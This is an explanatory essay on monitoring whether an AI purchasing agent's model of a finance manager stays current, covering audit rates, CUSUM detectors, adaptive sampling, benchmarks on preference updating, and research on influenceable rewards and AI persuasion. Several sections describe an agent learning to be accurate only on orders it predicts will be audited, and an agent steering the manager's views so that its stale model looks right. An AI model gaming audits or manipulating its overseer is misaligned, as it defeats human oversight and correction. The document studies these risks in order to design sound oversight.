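| Audit rate | Fresh answers | Time to the alarm | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 a day | 1.3 days | 131 |
| 1% | 10 a day | 13 days | 1,310 |
| 0.1% | 1 a day | 131 days | 13,100 |
| 0.001% | 1 every 100 days | 36 years | 1.31 million |

The last row uses the coin from Christiano's counterfactual loop. At that rate, the system would make about 13 million decisions before detecting that the finance manager had changed her mind, which would probably take longer than the rest of her career.

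The number of extra errors before the alarm doesn't depend on how many decisions the agent makes in a day. If 1,000 copies of the agent share one model of the manager, Christiano's coin produces ten answers a day, and the alarm comes in 13 days instead of 36 years. But the copies still make 1.31 million extra wrong decisions in those 13 days. A few reviews a day across many copies may keep a person in practice, as Christiano says, but they don't limit the damage from an outdated model.

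### Setting the rate by the errors it lets through

The company should therefore decide how many extra errors it can tolerate and calculate the audit rate from that number. If it can tolerate 200, it needs $q = 0.10 \times 131/200$, or about 6.6%. The manager would then audit about 66 answers a day, which takes a little over an hour.

If the company can put a price on errors, it can also calculate the cheapest rate. Suppose the manager changes her mind about once in every $M$ decisions, each answer costs $a$, and each extra error costs $b$. Over $M$ decisions, the answers cost $aqM$ and the extra errors cost $b(p_1-p_0)n/q$. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

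$$q = \sqrt{\frac{b\,(p_1-p_0)\,n}{a\,M}}.$$

If she changes her mind once a working year (250,000 decisions) and an error costs as much as 20 minutes of her time, the cheapest rate is about 3.2%. She would judge 32 orders a day, and the alarm would come after four days and about 400 extra errors. The company doesn't need to know these quantities precisely because, with the square root, the cheapest rate only doubles if she changes her mind four times as often.

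The audit rate needs to be higher for two reasons. First, the test needs only 131 answers if the manager never slips, but 243 with a 5% slip rate, so a 1% audit lets through about 2,400 extra errors. Second, a small change does less harm per day but can do more in total because it takes much longer to detect. The averaged CUSUM score needs about 2,800 answers to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, which takes 280 days at a 1% audit rate. In that time the agent makes about 5,600 extra errors, roughly four times as many as after the larger change. If that many extra errors over nine months would be unacceptable, a 1% audit isn't enough, however quickly it catches larger changes.

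A higher audit rate also brings false alarms sooner. A limit that allows one false alarm per 10,000 answers produces one about every 1,000 days at ten answers a day, but about every 300 days at 32. The company can raise the limit to compensate, and each detection then takes only a few more answers.

### Asking less while all looks well

So far, the company has asked the overseer questions at a constant rate. But most answers collected while the model is accurate only confirm that it is accurate. Asking rarely while the model seems accurate, and often when there are signs that it isn't, would require fewer questions.

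Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modified the CUSUM to do this. Their version works with the logarithm of the score, $W$, which starts at zero. For the purchasing agent, each disagreement adds 1.10 and each agreement subtracts 0.11. Where the ordinary CUSUM would reset $W$ to zero, the data-efficient version lets it go negative, and the company then skips orders until $W$ has climbed back:

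$$W_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \max(W_k + \log L_{k+1},\, -h) & \text{if } W_k \ge 0 \text{ (ask about the next order)} \\ \min(W_k + \mu,\, 0) & \text{if } W_k < 0 \text{ (skip the next order)} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_{k+1}$ is the likelihood ratio of the new answer, and $\mu$ is a small fixed step that sets how fast $W$ recovers during a skip. The floor $-h$ limits how long a skip can last. The alarm goes off when $W$ passes the usual limit.

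While the model is sound, the company asks the manager about a fraction of orders roughly equal to $\mu/(\mu+K)$, where $K$ is the average fall in $W$ per answer, about 0.051 here. To ask about 1% of orders on average, the company sets $\mu$ to about 0.0005. If the manager agrees with the model when $W$ is zero, $W$ falls to −0.11 and the company skips the next 217 orders. If she disagrees, $W$ rises to 1.10 and the company asks about every order until $W$ is below zero again, which takes at least ten agreements.

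Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that this version causes no more false alarms than the ordinary CUSUM with the same limit, and that it adds at most a fixed amount to the delay, however high the limit is. Random skipping multiplies the whole delay by $1/q$. In their simulations, the average of a noisy measurement rose by 0.75 standard deviations. Using half the measurements added only a little delay, and using a quarter added about six time steps. At the half rate, the method did considerably better than random skipping, although they show the difference only in a graph.

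The gain for the purchasing agent could be much larger because its audit rate is low. If the audit rate averages 1% before the change, their formulas give an alarm about 2,100 orders after the change, compared with 13,100 for random skipping. The agent would make about 210 extra wrong decisions instead of 1,310.

That calculation assumes the manager can answer as fast as the orders come in. Once the model is stale, the method needs about 100 answers nearly in a row, and she would be tired and answering carelessly long before the end. If the company never asks her about more than 40 orders a day, the alarm comes after about five days and 500 extra errors, still well under half the figure for asking at random. The method also depends on the error rates it was built for. If the error rate rises only to 7%, $W$ still tends to fall, so the company keeps skipping most orders.

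*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) describes an earlier version, which tracks the probability $p$ that the change has already happened. The company asks only while $p$ is above a lower threshold, and raises the alarm when $p$ passes an upper one. While the company isn't asking, $p$ rises at each decision to $p + (1-p)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the assumed chance of a change per decision. In simulations, this method used up to 70% fewer observations before the change than a test that used every observation, and the delay in detecting it was at most 10% longer. The method requires a guess at how often the manager changes her mind, but it also lets the company use news about her. If she is promoted, the company can raise $p$ at once and start asking again.

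### Adding machine-made labels

A second AI model, a *labeller*, can also save the manager's time by guessing her answers on orders that nobody asks her about. Some guesses will be wrong, but a few real answers can correct for the errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works this way.

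For each order, let $d$ be 1 if the manager's real answer differs from the overseer model's prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\tilde d$ be the same, but with the labeller's guess in place of her answer. In each period, the company has $n$ orders with real answers and $N$ with guesses only. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{not asked}} \tilde d_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{asked}} \left(d_i - \eta\,\tilde d_i\right),$$

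where $\eta$ sets how much weight the guesses get. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the labeller disagrees with the overseer model on 12% of the orders nobody asked about. On the 100 orders the manager judged, she disagreed with the model 15 times and the labeller did so 11 times. The labeller therefore misses four points of error, and the estimate is $12 + 15 - 11 = 16\%$.

The estimate is right on average even if the labeller is poor, as long as the company chose the 100 orders at random. A good labeller makes the estimate less variable. If its disagreements correlate at 0.5 with the manager's and there are plenty of guesses, the company needs about a quarter fewer real answers for the same precision. Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ from recent data, so a useless labeller gets little weight.

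They tested the monitor with one real label and 15 machine-made ones at each step. In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error passed the agreed limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and one that used only real labels did so at about step 800. In another experiment, a small language model received increasingly hard questions and passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the one with only real labels at about step 530. The timing depended heavily on which labeller they used. With a fixed $\eta$, the alarm came at step 461 with the strongest labeller, GPT-4.1, and at step 528 with the weakest, which was barely earlier than with real labels alone.

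These savings are modest, and they come from a favourable case. The pictures and questions changed, but the right answers to them didn't, so a good labeller could still supply those answers. When a manager changes her mind, the right answers change too, and a labeller that learned from her old answers is as out of date as the overseer model. After she turns against a supplier, both still predict that she will approve its orders, and only her real answers reveal the change. The labeller helps to detect a change of view only if it has newer information than the overseer model, such as the memo about a spending freeze.

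Using the overseer model instead of a second model to label the orders doesn't help when the measure is a simple count of right and wrong predictions. The overseer model always agrees with itself, so every $\tilde d$ is zero, and the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{n}\sum d_i$, the plain disagreement rate on the real answers.

Zhang and colleagues got a small benefit from self-labelling, with an alarm at about step 760 instead of 790. But they used a squared loss, which compares the model's stated confidence with the right answer. With this loss, the model's confidence helps account for which pictures are hard. It gives no information about whether the manager has changed, because the model stays just as confident about her old views after she drops them.

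### Asking where the answer is uncertain

The company can also choose which orders to ask about. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating an average human judgment from many AI judgments and few human ones. The method asks a human about each item with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of the human answer, given everything known about the item beforehand. It learns these standard deviations from earlier answers. It then weights each human answer by the inverse of its probability of being collected, so that asking more often about uncertain items doesn't bias the average.

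For the purchasing agent, the company needs to estimate the disagreement rate. If the model errs on 3% of office orders and 23% of software orders, the standard deviations are 0.17 and 0.42, so the company should ask about software orders at 2.5 times the rate for office orders. If it can ask about 1% of all orders, and there are nine office orders for every software order, it should ask about roughly 0.9% of office orders and 2.1% of software orders. It would then need about an eighth fewer answers than with a uniform audit to estimate the disagreement rate with the same precision.

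Gao and colleagues found savings of a similar size. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between AI answers, their full method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. In a simulation that changed only the choice of items, their method needed 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing. Asking for labels where the AI judges were uncertain did about as well as uniform auditing, and asking where the judges disagreed did markedly worse. So asking the overseer about cases where an AI system is uncertain may not reduce the number of labels needed.

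Gao and colleagues' method assumes that people's answers follow a fixed pattern, which makes it risky for detecting drift. It asks least where the manager has been most predictable. Suppose she has approved every order from a large supplier for two years, so the company asks her about only 0.2% of them. If she then turns against the supplier, the agent will place, on average, about 500 orders she would refuse before anyone asks her about one. With a uniform 1% audit, it would place about 100. The method does give every item a minimum chance of selection, and for detecting a change of view, that minimum matters more than the rest of the allocation.

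### Random, balanced and event-triggered questions

A purely random audit is equally likely to pick any order, so it rarely picks one from a small category. If the company signs one lease a day, a 1% audit picks a lease about once every 100 days. If the company instead divides the manager's ten daily answers equally among 20 categories, the manager judges a lease every two days.

Equal division makes it slower to detect a rise in error in the large categories. Suppose office supplies make up half of all orders. A random audit yields five answers a day about them, enough to detect a rise in their error from 5% to 15% in 26 days. Equal division yields one answer every two days, and detection takes 262 days. A sensible compromise is to guarantee each category a few answers a month, with more for those where mistakes are expensive, and to choose the rest at random from all orders.

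Event-triggered questions are the cheapest way to catch a change with a visible cause. Suppose the board announces a spending freeze on Monday. The company can put 67 affected orders to the manager that day, in two sittings, and run the one-off test. If the error on those orders has risen to 15%, it has a 90% chance of finding out by the evening instead of waiting two weeks for the routine audit. The choice of orders should follow from the event:

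- **A new job or wider budget:** orders of the size or kind that she didn't handle before.
- **A new law:** orders that the law affects, after the company has given the model the text. Otherwise the test measures only that the model hasn't heard of it.
- **An illness:** a mix of ordinary orders once she is well enough to read them properly, because approvals from someone exhausted are poor evidence of her views.

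Many changes of judgment reverse, so the company should ask again a month or two later before treating the new answers as permanent. It should also exclude these answers from its estimate of the overall error rate, because it chose to ask about orders where it expected trouble.

Events can't be the only trigger, because people often change their minds for no reason that anyone else can see.

### Why some questions must stay random

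A company might ask the manager only about orders for which the overseer model's prediction is uncertain, and let the agent act alone on the rest. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses the same arrangement in software development. An automatic evaluation scores each proposed change to an AI product. The developer releases high-scoring changes, drops low-scoring ones, and runs an experiment on real users only for those in between.

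Under this rule, the company learns the true effect only of the changes in between. Schultzberg proves that the data it collects are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the changes it releases untested, so no statistical test can determine that rate, even with more data of the same kind. The remedy is to run experiments on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise release untested. He leaves the best size of that share as an open problem.

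His checks are experiments on users rather than questions to an overseer, but his argument also applies here because it depends only on which cases lack answers. If the manager never sees the orders that the model is confident she would approve, she could come to oppose all of them without any change in the company's records. Every order, however routine, therefore needs some chance of being sent to her.

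The agent must also be unable to predict which orders the company will check. Suppose the manager always judges the first ten orders of the morning, which are mostly routine restocking. The measured disagreement rate could stay at 3% while the error rate on the rest of the day's orders climbs to 15%. This can happen without any deception by the agent. But if the company also retrains or rewards the agent based on these checks, the training favours accuracy on the checked orders. An agent that can recognise those orders may become accurate on them and less accurate on the rest, and the audit will not detect the problem.

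The basic data-efficient CUSUM has this weakness because, after an agreement, the next question comes exactly 218 orders later. The company can make that gap random by giving each order a 1-in-218 chance of prompting the next question, which removes the pattern and keeps nearly all of the saving. Event-triggered questions can't replace the random ones, because anyone who has read the memo can guess which orders will be checked.

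The company should record the agent's prediction and decision before drawing the random number, and should draw it using a program that the agent can't read or influence. The agent shouldn't see the running score either, because a high score means that the company is about to ask about every order. Even if the manager's answers would arrive too late to stop a bad order, the company should keep selecting orders in the same way and not switch to ones that can wait, because her views may have changed least on those.

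## Can a system notice a change of view without asking?

Every audit question takes a minute of the finance manager's time, and even with a good schedule, hundreds of wrong orders go out before the alarm sounds. But she also reveals her views unprompted, in emails, meeting notes and complaints about orders already sent. A capable AI model that read all of these might notice a change of view without asking. Researchers have tested this ability mainly on simulated users of AI assistants.

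### Life events that imply a new preference

Li and colleagues surveyed how often people's everyday preferences change and used the results to build a test for AI models. The model reads about six months of conversation between a simulated user and an assistant, during which life events change what the user wants. The user mentions each event without stating the new preference, although some later conversations do express it. The model must then choose which of five replies to a new message best fits what the user wants now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies often matches the old preference.

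In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia asks for support after a breakup and says she likes imagery and stories. Over the next two months, events including a fire at her restaurant and a national award lead her to prefer step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The right reply gives her three steps for the next day, while a reply based on her old preference tells her a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall.

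Li and colleagues gave 4,245 such questions to 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five AI models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history. When they also kept questions that only three or four of the five had got wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%.

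Changes of preference weren't the main difficulty either. On average, the models got 27.9% of questions right when the preference had stayed the same and 25.1% when it had changed. Their choice of wrong answers is better evidence of a failure to update. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would fall on the outdated one. All 25 models chose it more often, in 29.2% of errors on average. But most of this effect comes from the questions that OpenAI's o3 model generated, where the figure was 38.2%. On the questions from the two other generators it was 25.7% and 24.6%, close to an even spread.

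A smaller experiment with two newer models is more informative. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models read:

| Material the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

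These scores aren't comparable with the 52.8%, because the 200 questions are a special selection. But the models did no better when they had only the relevant conversations to read, so their problem wasn't finding the evidence in a long history. GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply more often (38% of the time instead of 29.5%). One sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Some of Gemini's gain may not have come from the information, since an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox raised its score by almost 5 points.

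People could usually make the inference. Three annotators read the user's side of the conversation about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference on 52 of 60 questions. They had an easier task, because the researchers told them which preference to think about and what it used to be. The purchasing agent's company could give its model the same help by showing it a memo and the manager's past approvals of one kind of order, then asking whether the memo is likely to change what the manager approves.

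Somebody has to find the memo first, and an ordinary search of past messages may miss it. Li and colleagues used keyword search to find the ten most relevant turns of conversation for each question. It found the conversation about the life event 18.5% of the time, compared with 22.1% for picking turns at random. A message about a fire doesn't mention reply styles, and a memo about falling sales may not mention desks, so a keyword search may miss both.

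### Having the news and acting on it

An assistant can also have the news in front of it and still act on the old information. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The researchers bury both remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations, then test the model with three kinds of question:

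- **A direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **A request that assumes the old fact:** since the user rides every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- **An ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine language models tested, getting 55.2% of the questions right. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model, got 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. The other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied greatly with the kind of question. They also depended on whether the two remarks were about the same fact, such as where the user lives, or the second affected the first only indirectly, as with the broken leg.

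| Kind of question | Same fact | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the test questions, and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers, so its lead over the other models may be exaggerated. But the grader agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time, and a bias towards Gemini can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much worse when the request assumed the old fact.

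The low scores on those requests matter most for the purchasing agent, because orders often arrive in that form, for example "please get ten more chairs from our usual supplier". The agent may place the order even if it can say, when asked directly, that the manager has turned against that supplier.

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves memories for a language model. On direct questions and requests that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, it failed on 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the requests. One reason is that it rarely connected the two remarks when the second arrived. The old remark was among the three closest memories in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model that scored 8.7% by itself, so a stronger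 model might make better use of what LightMem retrieves. Chao and colleagues' own prototype, which checks old memories as new information arrives, scored 68% with the same model.

Some of the intended inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday, so a sensible assistant would ask.

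### Detectors that use no answers

Statistical monitoring can also work without fresh answers. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to do this. They train a second model to estimate, from the details of a case, how large the main model's error is likely to be. This requires cases with known answers, but only at the start. They use some of those cases to choose a cut-off for the estimated error, above which they flag a prediction as probably bad. They then track the share of new cases flagged.

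The second model needn't be accurate, as long as it mostly ranks bad predictions above good ones. The method relies on a simple inequality:

$$\text{share of bad predictions} \;\ge\; \text{share flagged} \;-\; \text{share flagged wrongly}.$$

The company can count the flagged cases without asking anyone. It can't count the wrongly flagged ones, so it uses their share in the original data and assumes that this share, averaged over the time since monitoring began, hasn't risen. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, this assumption held only about half the time, but the violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

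In the most realistic test, models trained on 2014 US census data from one state predicted who earned more than $50,000 in other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. Even with that many misses, it is useful as a monitor because it takes none of the manager's time.

For the purchasing agent, a CUSUM on the share of orders flagged would work well when the mix of orders changes. Suppose the second model flags software orders because the overseer model is often wrong about them. If software suddenly grows from 10% to 60% of orders, the share flagged also grows, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about a dozen orders.

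A pure change of mind does not make an alarm more likely. The detector observes changes in how common each kind of order is, but its estimate of the error rate on each kind comes from the original answers. If the manager turns against a large supplier, the overall error can triple while the same orders keep arriving and the second model flags as many as before. The method's guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector could miss this change forever without violating the guarantee.

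Her change of mind would be detectable only if it also changed the orders, for example because her colleagues heard about it and stopped requesting that supplier's goods.

### Learning from corrections

If the manager complains about a bad order, the agent gets information without asking. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove how much such corrections can reduce mistakes. Suppose a user's preferences change at most $K$ times over $T$ decisions, with $K$ at least 1, and the agent is never unsure enough to ask before it acts. If it also ignores feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$. If it updates after its first mistake following each change, it makes at most $K$ mistakes.

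The proof of the first half uses a case with two possible actions and a single change, which is equally likely to come at any decision. At decision $t$, the change has already happened with probability $t/T$. An agent that follows the old preference is wrong with that probability, and one that follows the new preference is wrong with probability $1 - t/T$. Even if the agent always picks the safer option,

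$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\!\left(\frac{t}{T},\, 1-\frac{t}{T}\right) \;\approx\; \frac{T}{4}.$$

The agent would make about 62,500 mistakes in a working year of 250,000 orders if such a change affected every order, and about 6,900 if it affected one in nine.

This half of the result assumes that the agent observes exactly the same things no matter when the change comes. An angry email or a memo would break that assumption, so the proof doesn't rule out learning from unprompted signals. The proof also requires an agent that never asks beforehand. That requirement is odd, because an agent that knew a change could come at any time would become unsure, and under Liang and colleagues' definition it should then ask. So the result is about agents that stay confident when they shouldn't. Asking at random would also avoid the problem, since a 1% audit would reveal a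 mistake after about 100 affected orders, however long the agent had been running.

The second half assumes that the user corrects every mistake, and that one correction fixes all later decisions until the user's view next changes. Neither assumption is realistic for the finance manager, who never sees most orders. If she notices one wrong order in 50, the agent will make about 50 mistakes before she corrects one. If her new view affects 20 kinds of order and each needs its own correction, it will make about 1,000. The number of mistakes still depends on how often she changes her mind, not on how long the agent runs.

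Noisy feedback does more damage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't handle mistaken corrections. Suppose the manager in the two-action case gives a verdict after every decision, and 5% of her verdicts are mistaken. An agent that always follows her latest verdict will keep being wrong 5% of the time, so its mistakes again grow in proportion to $T$.

The remedy is to wait for more evidence before switching. A CUSUM set to give at most one false alarm per 250,000 verdicts would need only about six verdicts to detect the change in this case. The number of mistakes per change then grows only with the logarithm of the running time. So noise makes updating after a single correction unreliable, but feedback still keeps mistakes roughly in line with the number of changes. This holds only if slips are independent of one another. If the manager habitually lets bad orders pass,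 the agent can't tell her silence from approval.

Liang and colleagues also tested agents on AI-simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. In a household robot task, an agent that asked questions only when it was unsure succeeded 35.7% of the time after the change. An agent with no memory did better (44.8%), because the first agent was confident in its notes about the old preferences and stopped asking. An agent that learned from corrections after acting succeeded 68.3% of the time. In an online shopping task, the gap between the agent that asked when unsure and the one that learned from corrections was smaller, at 56.0% against 66.9%. The robot task was harsh because it systematically reversed each user's preferences, but a purchasing agent that consults the manager only about doubtful orders can be expected to fail in the same way.

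### Deciding when to ask

Unprompted signals are too unreliable to replace the manager's answers, but they can still be worth acting on. Suppose an AI model reads the manager's messages every day for signs that she has changed her mind, which she does once a working year. The model flags half of these changes on the day they happen, and falsely flags 2% of other days. In an average year it gives about five false flags and half a real one, so only about one flag in eleven is real. If the agent changed its predictions after each flag, it would usually make them worse.

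If the company instead runs the 67-answer check after each flag, the manager answers about 370 extra questions a year, or six hours' work. When the flag is real, the check will probably confirm the change within a day, rather than the 13 days a 1% audit takes, which prevents about 1,200 wrong orders. The model can also suggest which orders to ask about, and a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes.

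The random audit still has to find the half of her changes that produce no flag.

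## Which changes of view should the model follow?

For a year the finance manager refused every order from a certain furniture supplier. Now she approves them, and her repeated approvals show that the change is real. Whether the AI purchasing agent should start placing those orders by itself depends on why she changed.

| Why she now approves | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New information | An inspection shows that the supplier has fixed its safety problems | Follow the change |
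| Reflection | She decides she was too harsh about one late delivery | Follow it if she still thinks so in a few weeks |
| Changed circumstances | The only other supplier has closed | Follow it until another one opens |
| Tiredness | She approved the orders at the end of a long session | Ignore it |
| Outside pressure | A director who owns shares in the supplier has threatened her job | Ignore it, and tell someone who can deal with the director |
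| Influence by the agent | The agent's order notes have praised the supplier for three months | Wait until she has judged such orders without the notes |

Her answers could look the same in all six cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* similarly distinguishes legitimate changes from morally arbitrary ones, and leaves open whether an AI system should follow the earlier view, the later one or neither. Influence by the agent is the hardest case, because the agent is shaping the judgment that is supposed to control it. This case also overlaps with new information, since the praise in the notes may be true.

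### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Reinforcement learning usually treats what a person wants as a fixed *reward function*, a rule that scores each action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has a set of world states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of AI actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set $\Theta$ of states of mind the person could be in. Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A transition function gives the probability of the next world state and the next state of mind together:

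$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The AI's action $a_t$ can therefore change the state of mind in which the person judges its next action. "Maximise the person's reward" then has no definite meaning until somebody decides which state of mind should determine the reward.

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it doesn't, he is his natural self. Natural Bob scores showing them at −100 and not showing them at 10. Conspiracy-theorist Bob scores showing them at 100 and not showing them at −100. Over ten steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

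| Whose scores count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

A system that satisfies Bob's current preferences at each step accepts one bad score to get nine good ones. Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he started out as his natural self. If the system had learned his preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him that way and pull him back if he ever lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

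Another story fits the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way. A critic could reply that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect all of that information.

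### Eight objectives, none of them safe everywhere

Carroll and colleagues use several such examples to compare eight objectives. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could push him to become one, but he would then come to hate it. In another, a website can serve clickbait, which people enjoy today but makes them distrust the site later.

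| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob, even with only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry |
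| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | Never nudges Diana |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice; can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Never nudges Diana |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always qualifies. Doing nothing does always meet the first condition, but it fails the second whenever another policy would be better for one version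 and no worse for the rest. When the versions disagree as sharply as Bob's do, though, doing nothing is the only policy that meets both conditions.

So six of the eight objectives permit influence that most people would object to, and the other two are so averse to risk that the system may do nothing useful. The examples show that none of these objectives is safe in every setting, but they are tiny and use numbers that Carroll and colleagues picked, so they can't show how often real systems would fail. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

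### The same dilemma for an overseer model

A model of the finance manager that is never updated corresponds to the initial-reward objective, and it becomes outdated as her views change. Updating the model after every change corresponds to the real-time objective, but this gives the agent an incentive to change her views.

Suppose the manager's views have changed and the agent's error has risen from 5% to 15%. The company can bring it back to 5% by updating the model, but the error would also fall to 5% if the agent persuaded her to return to the views that the old model predicts. The disagreement rate would be the same in both cases, and the CUSUM would not raise an alarm in either, since it detects only increases. The easiest manager to predict is one who approves everything, because a model that always predicts approval is never wrong about her.

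This can happen without the agent planning it. If the agent writes a short note with each order and its training rewards approved orders, the training will strengthen whatever wording gets orders approved.

Whether training rewards an agent for changing someone's view also depends on the period over which it counts results. Suppose the agent earns a point per approved order. If it lobbies for a supplier that the manager dislikes, it loses 200 points in early refusals, then gains ten points a day once she changes her mind. It needs 20 days of these gains to recover the loss, so training discourages the lobbying if it counts only one week of results and rewards it if it counts a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the average real-time reward after the change is higher than the best available without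 it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the change.

Training a system only on short-term results isn't a complete remedy. If a misleading note gets today's order approved but loses the manager's trust next month, training that counts only today's results rewards the approval without penalizing the loss of trust.

### Experiments on AI influence

This question matters because AI systems can change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI persuaders moved them by 12.9 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and ordinary people by 4.7.

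The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This makes it hard to separate influence from information, which is the purpose of the table of cases at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues also identify a risk that AI could persuade the people who audit AI systems, though they didn't test this.

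A shopping experiment comes closer to the case of the purchasing agent. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Of the people using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Only 22.3% of that chatbot group noticed any steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but fewer noticed the steering (14.6%).

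An AI system can change people's views without presenting an argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People who were given slanted autocomplete suggestions while writing about contested questions shifted their own attitudes towards the assistant's. The questions included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A purchasing agent that offers to draft the manager's reasons for her could have the same effect.

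The evidence on moral judgments is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed them with a chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. The comparison stories started near the middle, at an average of 5.4, so they would hardly show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but a better test would have the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle.

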